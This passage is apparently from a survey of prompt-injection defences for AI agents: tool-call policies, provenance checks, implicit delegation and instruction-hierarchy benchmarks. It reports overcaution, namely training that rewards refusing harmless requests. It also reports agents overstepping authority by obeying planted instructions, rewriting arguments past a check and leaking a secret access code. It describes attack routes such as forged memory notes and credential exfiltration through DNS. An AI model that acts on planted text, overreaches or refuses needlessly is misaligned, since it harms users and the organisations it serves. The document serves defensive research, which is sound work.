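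### Progent: policies on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that checks a tool's name and argument values against rules that allow or forbid certain calls. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A rule might allow a payment only if the account is in the register. But Progent doesn't track where a value came from, so if a rule allowed payments to any account, the system would treat the number from the email and the number from the register alike.

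Its main addition is a way to change the rules as the agent works. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, then proposes updates as new information arrives. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing new. Any other update is an expansion and requires approval. A solver, a program that can determine whether any call would satisfy P′ but not P, makes this comparison, so an injected instruction can't talk its way past it.

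In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the policy model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. These rules expand the agent's permissions and need approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy model restricts posts to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Following it would require permission to send email, another expansion that the approver can refuse.

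The guarantee is only as strict as the policy the agent starts with or one that someone later approves. If the first policy allowed payments to any account, an update that left only a thief's account would count as a restriction, so Progent would apply it without requiring approval, and the correct payment would no longer go through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related objection, that text in a tool's results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver detects any such change, so the remaining risk is that the approver accepts it.

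### AGATE and Context-to-Execution Integrity: approving one exact action

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that treats who authorised an action and where its data came from as separate questions. The system accepts an approval only if the software that runs the agent reports it as an event or the operator configured it beforehand, so text in a document, message or memory file cannot create one. Each user approval applies to one session, one tool and one exact set of arguments. By default, it covers three uses and expires after 30 minutes. If a manager approves a payment and the agent then changes the account number, the new request needs a new approval.

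For the second question, AGATE records fingerprints of 12-character fragments of what the agent reads and looks for them in outgoing data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a maintenance guide that instructs an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. The value is really the server's secret credential. The agent is allowed to read the file and to update the record, so only a check that connects the two steps can detect the leak.

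Fides treats anything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, even if it shares no words with the original. AGATE looks for matching fragments, so it can miss a paraphrase. This happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, where a forged note in a memory file claimed the user had given standing permission to delete a mailbox. AGATE refused a call because of where its data came from, but the agent then rewrote the arguments, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool.

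Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, requires three kinds of authority for the same action. Each protected argument needs authority for its value, the call's effect needs authority, and so does the decision to make the call at this moment. The rule for arguments is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

W is text that an attacker could have written, X is a protected argument, and D is a "typed release", a value that trusted code has checked and allowed into one particular field. For example, if Harlow's email mentions invoice 1047, the code could confirm that 1047 is an unpaid invoice from Harlow and release the number into the invoice field. That wouldn't let the email fill in the account number or establish that anyone had approved the invoice. The release is an automatic endorsement, and its usefulness depends on what the code checks. Here the code confirms that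 the invoice exists and is unpaid, but not that the company should pay it now.

If an email leads the agent to pick a tool, the system also counts that choice as influenced by the email, even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list. Permission to call the tool is a single-use token, so text in an email can't trigger a second payment after the first. For shell commands, the authorised action includes the surrounding settings as well as the command, because an attacker could change a setting to make a harmless command do something else.

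### Results under attack

The table below includes results for Fides, Progent and Context-to-Execution Integrity on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on Agent Security Bench, which has ten types of agent and five attack templates. The Fides and Progent figures in this table are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

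| System | Test | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fides | AgentDojo, with attackers who know the agent's tools | 152 successful attacks | 0 (21 with the policy check off) |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% (0% with a human reviewer) |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% of attacks succeeded | 3.9% |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | AgentDojo, 720 runs | No comparable figure | No unauthorised action among the 204 that passed the full check |
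| Context-to-Execution Integrity | 400 runs on code repositories | No comparable figure | No unauthorised action |

The policy check is why Fides' row shows zero successful attacks. When Costa and colleagues added the check to an ordinary agent that doesn't hide text in variables, no attack succeeded either. Hiding text mainly lets the agent do more work before the check blocks it. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against the full system, but the researchers examined them by hand and concluded that none was a real breach.

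The labels in that test were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't label its data this way, because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. The result shows that the check works when the labels cover every route an attacker uses, but it doesn't show how often real labels would do so.

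In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results don't test its guarantee that unapproved expansions are blocked. The fall in the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% shows that a model can write fairly good policies, even when it reads untrusted text while updating them. The first policy alone, without updates, lowered the rate to 2.5%. The researchers also tried three adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and may, for instance, tell the policy model to allow every tool. These raised the success rate only slightly. The 0% rate with human review assumes a reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address, and those refusals are most of what the attacker has to overcome.

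Progent makes less difference when the agent's model is more resistant to attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Santos-Grueiro's zeros mean that no action passed the check without the authority his policies required. In one adversarial test, models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases, and none took effect. The zeros are good evidence that the software works as he designed it to, but they can't show that the policies required the right things.

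Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE in 12 business scenarios. It refused 28 requests when the operator had declared all 22 tools and 19 when the operator had declared none, though refusals for lack of authorisation rose from 5 to 11. One attack can cause several refusals, so these counts don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented, and the researchers don't measure how much it reduces successful attacks. In one scenario with no declared tools, a forged memory recorded that the user had approved refunds indefinitely, and AGATE refused the refund call because no real approval existed.

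The same researchers also ran attacks without AGATE, and the results suggest why it is risky to rely on the model to notice an attack. Agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when it was apparent from the text, and in 23 of 52 when routine wording concealed it. The two sets of runs used different scenarios, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL (through its interpreter), Fides, Progent, AGATE and Context-to-Execution Integrity all make the final check with ordinary software, which applies the same rule every time. This check can guarantee that an untrusted value won't reach a protected argument without an endorsement, or that an agent won't gain a permission without approval. Each guarantee holds only if the policy is sound, every route to an action goes through the check, and any labels or other records of origin the system uses are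 correct.

Labels can be wrong from the start. Fides, CaMeL, Progent and Context-to-Execution Integrity treat the user's request as trusted, so if the manager pastes Harlow's email into the request, the email's text becomes trusted too. AGATE doesn't treat the request as trusted, because the user might misuse the agent, so text in a request can't authorise anything. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document's label if a classifier finds no injected instructions in it, but warn that this could weaken the guarantee.

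Software can label a record as more trusted than it should be, even when the record is accurate. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to change their password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transactions' untrusted descriptions but showed their amounts, which it treated as trusted. The model classified a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without breaking any rule. But the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider can control that value even if the bank records it correctly.

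Complete mediation means that every route to a protected action passes through the check. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its tools, which requires no change to the agent, but it then doesn't check tools built into the agent. Among the products that Zhang and colleagues tested, AGATE can block calls in DeepSeek Harness, but in OpenCode the tested version only records them. They also observed an effect about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, with no matching entry in the record.

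The policy itself can also have flaws. When Santos-Grueiro audited his own policies for 24 tools and other places where an agent can cause an effect, he found 18 problems, nine of them severe. They included approvals accepted in ordinary language and payloads that could change a system but weren't marked as such. He had designed the method and knew what to look for, so a company writing its first policy will probably do worse. AGATE's operator can limit a permission to certain recipients, but the check passes if any one recipient in the request matches. A message to Alice and Bob could therefore go out under a permission that names only Alice.

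Fides' confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can work out from the agent's behaviour. If the agent contacts an outside service only when a secret record contains a certain word, anyone who knows this and sees the contact can infer that the record contains that word. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would block almost every outside call after the agent had read anything secret.

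### False facts from authorised sources

None of these checks establishes that a trusted value is correct. If someone on the finance team types a thief's account number into the register, the number is trusted, the agent has authority to use it and the payment goes through. The same happens if a supplier closes an account and nobody updates the entry. The model can also misread a correct record and put a trusted value in the wrong field.

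These guarantees also largely exclude attacks that change only what the agent tells people. An email can make the quarantined model write an empty summary, which Fides may then deliver to the right person. Progent doesn't check text output. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because booking either hotel is within the user's request. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's description could change the facts in it, and that a person would be fooled too. That is a fair reason not to count these attacks as failures of Progent, but the user still ends up in the hotel the attacker chose. A stricter policy could require the hotel's name to come from a trusted source, but the agent couldn't then choose a hotel from an ordinary search.

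### When the plan depends on an untrusted document

Labels work best when the user's request determines the steps and the documents only supply values. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls would work for all possible data. By their count, 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Under Fides, reading the file lowers the conversation's label, so the check blocks the payment the user wanted for the same reason it would block an attack.

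No label can separate the two cases, because in both an untrusted document determines what the agent does. Someone with authority has to decide how much the document may determine. The user could approve each new permission, as in Progent, or the policy could set a fixed menu of actions and let the document's contents determine which one the agent takes. For an invoice that doesn't match the register, the purchasing agent's menu might be to hold the payment or ask the manager. The invoice's writer could then influence which of these happened, and so delay a payment, but couldn't send money to a new account. If the menu also included "pay the account on the invoice", the writer could choose that instead, and every later check would treat the choice as authorised.

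## How does an agent infer that it may act on a source?

Grants and fixed menus cover only the sources that somebody thought of beforehand. An agent that comes across any other source can leave it alone, ask about it, or infer permission to act on it from the source's context, the user's earlier decisions or the source's own record. The user's decisions are evidence of what the user wants, and the source's record is evidence of how often the source is right. Context can be evidence of either, so the two are easy to confuse.

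### Context and implicit delegation

Programmers often keep a file named AGENTS.md in a project's folder, with instructions for any coding agent that works there, such as how to run the tests. A user who asks an agent to add a feature rarely mentions this file. OpenAI still expects its models to act in line with it, and with README files and relevant code comments, because the user may have implicitly delegated authority to these sources. Implicit delegation means that a user is taken to have given a source authority without saying so. It is an exception to OpenAI's rule that tool outputs have no authority by default.

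OpenAI compares three sources to show the limits of the exception. An AGENTS.md file in the current project is likely to be more trustworthy than a file called "stuff.txt" in a downloads folder, and the model should not trust a random web page at all. The model should consider which tool call returned the text, how trustworthy that call is, how much the user probably knows about the instructions and controls them, and how well the instructions fit the user's request. People who work on a project can usually read and edit its AGENTS.md file, but they may have forgotten what is in their downloads folder, and they have no control over a stranger's web page.

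However, a file's location is only a rough guide to who controls it. If the user has just copied a project from the internet, a stranger wrote its AGENTS.md file, and the user may never have opened it. The main reason for trusting the file is then gone, even though it has the usual name and location.

Having weighed these factors, the model chooses one of four responses:

- It ignores instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task.
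- It follows instructions that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk.
- It asks if the user might have intended the instructions but they could have serious side effects.
- In all other cases it acts on its best guess, then states the assumption and its uncertainty prominently in the final answer.

An instruction can be relevant to the task and still be unsafe to follow. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives their income and social security number and asks whether they qualify for a US tax credit. The model finds a web page that recommends an instant check by opening a URL containing both numbers. This would help with the task if the page were honest, but it would also send the user's details to whoever runs the site. OpenAI wants the model to keep looking for a more legitimate source.

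With the fourth response, the user learns about the assumption only after the agent has acted on it. That is fine if the agent guessed wrongly about a file name, since the user can rename the file, but it is little help once a payment has gone to a thief. The purchasing agent should ask before following the wiki page. The page concerns payment procedure, so the manager might well want the agent to follow it, but any employee can edit it, and sending payment records to a shared mailbox could disclose them to the wrong people.

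Anthropic advises Claude on the narrower question of how far to believe what it reads. Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. It should treat instructions from either source only as information. If a reliable tool returns an error message and a command that would fix the error, Claude can believe the message without having to run the command.

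This leaves Claude another way to follow an AGENTS.md file. Anthropic asks it to look for a user's "background desiderata", the unstated standards a response should meet, such as not switching to a different programming language. A project's instruction file is good evidence of those standards, so Claude can run the tests as the file describes because the user probably wants that, even if the file has no authority. In ordinary cases, OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches should produce the same behaviour. Anthropic's seems cleaner because nobody has to work out the limits of a file's authority.

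### A user's earlier decisions

An agent can also use a person's past choices to predict whether they would allow something new. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this for requests to share personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel booking service. The possible answers were "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" and "never share". Five of the questions included data that the tool didn't need.

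The researchers then built a program to predict the answers:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a participant's earlier answers, along with their age group, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy.
2. A second system looks for participants with similar choices and predicts from what they did. This is collaborative filtering, which recommendation systems widely use. Its most confident predictions go into the language model's prompt.
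3. The language model predicts whether the participant would allow the new request and gives a confidence score.

Wu and colleagues' program agreed with 181 participants on 85.1% of their 7,563 decisions. A program that allowed every request would have scored 69.3%, because participants allowed 5,244 of them. Without any of a participant's earlier answers, Wu and colleagues' program scored only 66.9%, but with answers to one to four earlier queries it scored 77.7%. Wrongly sharing data can be worse than wrongly withholding it, and the full program allowed 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused.

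The program's accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only its highest-confidence predictions. Those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

Results also differed between domains. The table covers the six domains for which the researchers report the full program's accuracy. It shows that accuracy and how often participants chose each of the two permanent answers.

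| Domain | Always share | Never share | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 86.8% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 87.1% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 80.1% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 84.3% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% | 87.4% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 81.5% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between domains to how much people's choices vary within each domain. That fits finance but not smart home, which had some of the most consistent choices and the lowest accuracy. In finance, the program erred mostly on the side of caution, refusing 28.3% of the requests that participants had allowed. Across all domains, it refused 87.5% of the requests for payment method details that participants had allowed. It was more permissive in the social domain, where it allowed 23.3% of the requests that participants had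 refused.

Wu and colleagues calculated the headline accuracy only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the two options that ended in "ask me next time". On average, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so in more than half of their answers they asked to be consulted again. An assistant that predicted those answers and acted without asking would be ignoring that request.

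An agent can also agree with the user and still make a bad decision. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A program that learns from those choices will learn to make the same mistake. In Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, Brian Sathianathan of the software company Iterate.ai warns that attackers could also hide instructions in a PDF or a tool's description that gradually change what the agent counts as necessary data. The permission system would then follow the attacker's preferences while appearing to follow the user's. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants were making choices about an imaginary assistant.

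*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a coding agent's actions. The agent, also called Hedwig, records what a developer approves, rejects and corrects. A small statistical model then scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes. If the score is high, the agent goes ahead silently. If it is middling, the agent goes ahead but includes the action in a summary for the developer to inspect. If it is low, the agent stops and asks. Five approvals for one file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file, while three denials make it more likely. Any fixed rules the developer has set override the score.

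In a small test, Hedwig made 11 file changes for a simulated cautious developer. Another language model, acting as judge, decided that four of them needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked six times, including about all four. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent with the same preferences written in its instruction file, asked twice and missed the other two. For a simulated permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times when the judge thought no question was necessary, and Claude Code never asked. With so few actions and no real developers, the test shows little more than that the mechanism can work.

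Past approvals of actions may also give an agent little evidence about which sources it may act on. Suppose a developer has approved five changes to a file, and a comment on a web page then prompts the agent to make a sixth. None of the features that Shukla and colleagues name records where the idea for a change came from. If the sixth change resembles the others, the five approvals count in its favour, although the developer has never agreed to let the web page influence the code.

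### A source's record

The third basis for trust is how often a source has been right. Jøsang and Ismail proposed a simple way to calculate this in 2002, the beta reputation score. If a source has had s good outcomes and f bad ones, its score is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Under the formula, each outcome from the source has the same unknown chance of being good. Before any evidence, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s good and f bad outcomes, the chance has a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The score is the mean of that distribution, which is also the probability that the next outcome will be good if the assumptions hold.

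Suppose Harlow Packaging has sent the company 40 invoices, all sound. Its score is 41/42, or about 0.976. A supplier with no history scores 1/2, and one sound invoice raises that to only 2/3, so a source can't get a near-perfect score from little evidence. If Harlow's next invoice were false, its score would fall to 41/43, or about 0.953. A supplier with no false invoices needs 98 sound ones to reach 0.99.

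Does this mean the agent can be 97.6% confident in Harlow's email about its new bank account? It doesn't, because the 40 outcomes were all invoices. If Harlow has never changed its bank details before, it has no record for that type of message, and the formula gives 1/2, which is simply the starting value. A company that keeps one score per supplier would use 0.976 for the email anyway. The record also belongs to Harlow, and a thief who has taken over Harlow's mailbox isn't Harlow. (A genuine source's conduct can change too, which breaks the assumption of a fixed chance.)

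The score also does not reflect the amount at stake. A false invoice for £50 counts the same as one for £10,000, so a supplier can build up an excellent score on small orders. If the chance of a bad outcome is 1/42 and the company would lose the whole payment, the expected loss is about £55 on a payment of £2,300 and about £950 on one of £40,000. A company could reasonably accept the same score for the smaller payment but require more evidence for the larger one.

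### Why not list everything?

Despite these problems, an agent that never inferred permission would be hard to use. Wu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app can ask for permission at installation if its needs are known in advance, or while it runs if it needs only a few things. Neither method suits an agent that may need several unforeseen pieces of data for a single request, because asking about each one would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

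People may also be unable to write down their preferences in advance. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Unexpected events are difficult to list. The researchers also argue that developers often find out how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while.

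Coding agents are the best example of useful inference. A team writes its conventions in a file that every agent can find, so that nobody has to repeat them in every request. An agent that refused to act on the file until the user named it would produce code that the team had to correct. Mistakes often do little harm, because developers can test a change and reverse it.

Products already rely on some form of inference. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. It finds that the commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Users can't always control these guardrails, so people who are tired of approving every action may hand the decisions to a model without being able to see or change how it makes them.

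### Can reliability confer authority?

The main objection to inferred trust is that a good record makes a source believable but doesn't give it the right to direct the agent. Even if the company could be certain that everything Harlow tells it is true, a request from Harlow to pay an unapproved invoice would show only that Harlow wanted it paid.

The objection is weaker when a source only supplies a fact that the grant requires. If the manager's instruction means "pay each supplier at whatever account it really has", the agent has the authority to pay Harlow and lacks only the account number. A sufficiently reliable source could supply the number, even in an email worded as a request. The company would have to decide how much evidence to require, and a score of 1/2 should not be enough. But if the grant names the supplier register, the company has already decided which evidence counts, so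 another source can't replace the register just by being more accurate.

A source can also be evidence that someone else has authorised something. A wiki page that any employee can edit can't create a rule about payments, but it may accurately report a rule that the finance director made. The agent would then be acting on the director's rule, and the page would need to be reliable only as evidence that the rule exists.

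A source's reliability doesn't give it authority over an agent, even when following the source would produce better results than the agent's own judgement. Suppose an outside accounting service makes fewer payment errors than a company's agent. That is a good reason for the company to give the service authority, but it doesn't allow the agent to do so on the company's behalf, because, as Bucci and Lu argue, an automated system has only the authority that a principal gave it. Patients often follow a doctor's instructions because doing so produces better results than relying on their own judgement, but they are deciding about their own treatment, whereas the agent would be deciding about the company's money.

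A practical reason to keep inferred trust separate from explicit authorisation is that attackers can build up a good record or imitate a source that has one. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people, often by posing as someone they have reason to trust.

### Is implicit delegation a real grant?

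A defender of inference can reply that people often give permission without saying so, and that this implicit delegation doesn't depend on reliability. A homeowner who hires a decorator and leaves tins of paint in the hall has settled which paint to use. Similarly, a user who asks for a feature in a project with an AGENTS.md file has authorised the agent to follow the project's conventions. The agent only has to work out how far the permission goes, as it would with a vague written instruction.

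This reply seems right for ordinary coding work. If the user knows that coding agents follow such files and could have edited or removed this one, then asking for the feature without objecting to the file is good evidence of consent. The evidence is much weaker if the user has never seen the file.

But even a real grant has limits, and they have to come from the user. Suppose the AGENTS.md file contains one instruction to run the tests and another to upload the project's passwords to an outside server. A user who asks for a new feature could plausibly have meant the agent to run the tests, but not to upload the passwords. Adding a sentence to the file that gives it authority over passwords wouldn't change this, because a source can't extend its own grant.

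Inferring what the user meant is also a prediction, and the user may never have agreed to what the agent predicts. Wu and colleagues' program was wrong about 15% of the time, even though it was scored only on firm preferences and had a history of the person's choices. A wrong prediction about code formatting does little harm, but the same error rate would be unacceptable for payments.

Implicit permissions are also hard for other people to check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls for delegations that others can authenticate and audit, but an implicit delegation leaves no record. If the user and the agent's operator later disagree about what the agent had permission to do, they can argue only from the circumstances. The user may also find it hard to withdraw a permission they didn't realise they had given. *How Agents Ask for Permission*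 finds that few research systems let users edit or revoke even explicit permissions.

The reply does not justify trust that rests only on a source's record. Harlow sent the 40 sound invoices, but an implicit grant has to come from something the manager did. If the manager had seen five earlier supplier emails about new accounts and had told the agent to use the new account each time, those decisions would be some evidence of a standing permission. They would still be weak evidence that the agent may send £2,300 to an account nobody has checked, and the agent could settle the matter by asking.

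## How well do models tell authorised sources from unauthorised ones?

Whether a model follows a published ranking or infers which sources to trust, it has to work out where each piece of text came from and what that source may decide. Researchers usually test this by giving a model two conflicting instructions from different sources and checking which one it follows.

### Training a model to rank its sources

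In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced a ranking of instructions by message role, called the "instruction hierarchy", and trained a model to follow it. System messages came first, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset for teaching this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways such training can go wrong. A model may break a rule because the rule was complicated, even if it identified the right source to obey. A second model, used as a judge, may score answers wrongly. The model being trained may also learn to refuse harmless requests because doing so earns a high score.

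The dataset's tasks are simple enough that a short Python program, rather than a judge, can check whether the model obeys a high-priority instruction. Each task has one such instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a slot for a lower-priority message meant to make the model break it. During training, another model writes these conflicting messages and gets feedback on how the model being trained responds, which keeps the tasks hard as that model improves.

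Some training tasks penalise needless refusal. In one, the high-priority instruction gives a password and says it isn't confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal it fails. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out of training, the model's average score on instruction conflicts rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The model that refused more harmless requests would therefore have scored higher on a test containing only conflicts.

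The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the full dataset. The table shows some of their results.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of instruction conflicts | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
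| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The gains carried over to tests that don't resemble the training tasks, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to pass a Python script's checks. But the perfect score on OpenAI's own prompt injection test comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the public test shows a much smaller gain. OpenAI lists the fall in the last row and a fall in a user preference score under the heading "No capability regressions", while Guo and colleagues more accurately call both slight regressions.

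### A ranking doesn't settle permission

Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the i-th role's instructions, counting from the highest role down. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set isn't empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

A lower role's instruction therefore drops out only if no response could satisfy it together with everything above it.

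This rule allows too much if it is applied literally to tool results. The wiki page's instruction to copy payment records to a shared mailbox doesn't conflict with the instruction to pay the invoices, so a purchasing agent following the rule would do both, even though the page has no authority. A model could learn the ranking perfectly and still do something that nobody with authority asked for.

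*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) avoids this problem by counting a model as failing if it follows an instruction planted in a tool's output, even if it could also finish the user's task.

### Instructions from users and from tools

IH-Benchmark has 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 contain conflicting instructions. In some of these, a user asks for something that the system message forbids. In the rest, the user's request is harmless and a planted instruction arrives in an email, calendar, file, web page or other tool result. Many of the scenarios with planted instructions use a fixed record of a tool call, while others put the model in a simulated coding, retail or health support job and let it choose which tools to use. McCauley and colleagues at the company HiddenLayer ran every scenario five times on each of 32 model configurations.

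On average, the models resisted users' forbidden requests in 84.6% of cases, but they resisted planted instructions in only 69.6%. Both averages weight each category of requirement equally.

| Model | Resisted the user's request | Resisted the tool's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
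| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Models that did well on one part tended to do well on the other, but Grok 4.20 was a clear exception. A company that tested only whether Grok obeyed the company's rules would have learned little about how Grok handles a stranger's email.

How often models resisted a planted instruction also depended heavily on what it asked for. Models resisted 94.0% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets and 86.8% of those to disclose another ticket's details. They resisted only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what a tool had returned, and 45.9% of those to answer in another language. If the models were resisting because tool results have no authority to instruct them, the content of the instruction should matter much less. They may instead have learned to avoid certain actions. McCauley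 and colleagues can't rule out that developers had trained their models against some of the same behaviours.

A system message warning that tool outputs are untrusted helped on average. Models resisted 63.4% of planted instructions without a warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. But the effect varied widely between models. The detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's resistance from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Nova 2 Lite's only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

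The benchmark tests only one side of the distinction, because it never gives a tool's output real authority. McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, for instance when a system message requires the model to obey an authenticated permission checker. A model that ignored every instruction in every tool result would get a perfect score on that part of the benchmark, and would also ignore a project's AGENTS.md file. (The models weren't simply refusing to work. In a sample of 10,000 passes, a judge model rated 79% of the users' tasks as fully completed and another 17% as substantially completed.)

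### Finding the rule, ranking it and obeying it

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, investigate why models fail. In their account, a model has to identify the relevant instructions, work out which prevails, and follow it in the response. They used reasoning traces, the working that some models write before they answer, to see where each failure began. They treat a trace only as evidence of what the model computed, not as a certain record.

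Even the first step depends on context. In their example, a system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. An agent asked to summarise new emails only has to report the question. But if the user wants it to respond to new emails, the question becomes a request for a reply, and the obvious reply would break the rule. No fixed label of "instruction" or "data" would be right for the email in both cases.

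Kariyappa and Suh tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system message and a user message. They placed zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two messages, and longer gaps generally led to more failures. On rules about the form of an answer, Qwen with no gap mostly found both instructions but chose the wrong one. As the gap grew, it increasingly overlooked the system message. On safety tasks, Claude mostly failed at the last step, after reaching the right conclusion in its reasoning trace. In one such case, the system message contained a secret access code and an instruction never to reveal it. When a user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, the model noted the rule in its trace but included the access code in its answer.

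A smaller experiment with Gemma found that the model could identify a conflict between instructions and still follow the wrong one. The system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite a response in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. When the researchers asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it was almost always right.

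One defence based on this has the model check either its input or its draft answer as a separate step. Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better of the two checks removed 81% to 99% of failures on rules about form. Claude still failed many safety tasks, because the check often accepted refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

Most of these tests involve a user's message, but the finding about distance seems at least as important for agents. Eight exchanges is a short gap compared with a coding agent's turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A manager's instruction about payees could be far back by the time the agent opens the supplier's email.

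### Changing only the label on a source

Benchmarks of conflicting instructions usually change a message's source and content together. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the content fixed and changed only its provenance, the record of where it came from. They wrote 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action, and examined its choice of tool and of two of the tool's arguments. They gave the model a policy under which current user requests, trusted current records and explicit policies could determine these choices, but external notes and old records couldn't.

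For each choice, the researchers added one statement to a prompt that already held everything the model needed. The statement either supported the correct choice or competed with it. For example, if the correct choice was to exchange some items, a competing statement would be that the agent should cancel the order. Each statement appeared once labelled as trusted and current, and once labelled as untrusted and external.

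Across five models, the label (trusted or untrusted) changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. The change was often an improvement, so these figures are not error rates. With competing statements, switching the label from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong choice in 4.0% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 1.2%.

A low figure also doesn't mean that a model handled the sources well, since a model that ignored the labels entirely would score zero. The error rates are more informative.

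| Model | Errors with no added statement | Errors with a competing statement marked trusted | Errors with the same statement marked untrusted | Choices that changed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
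| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

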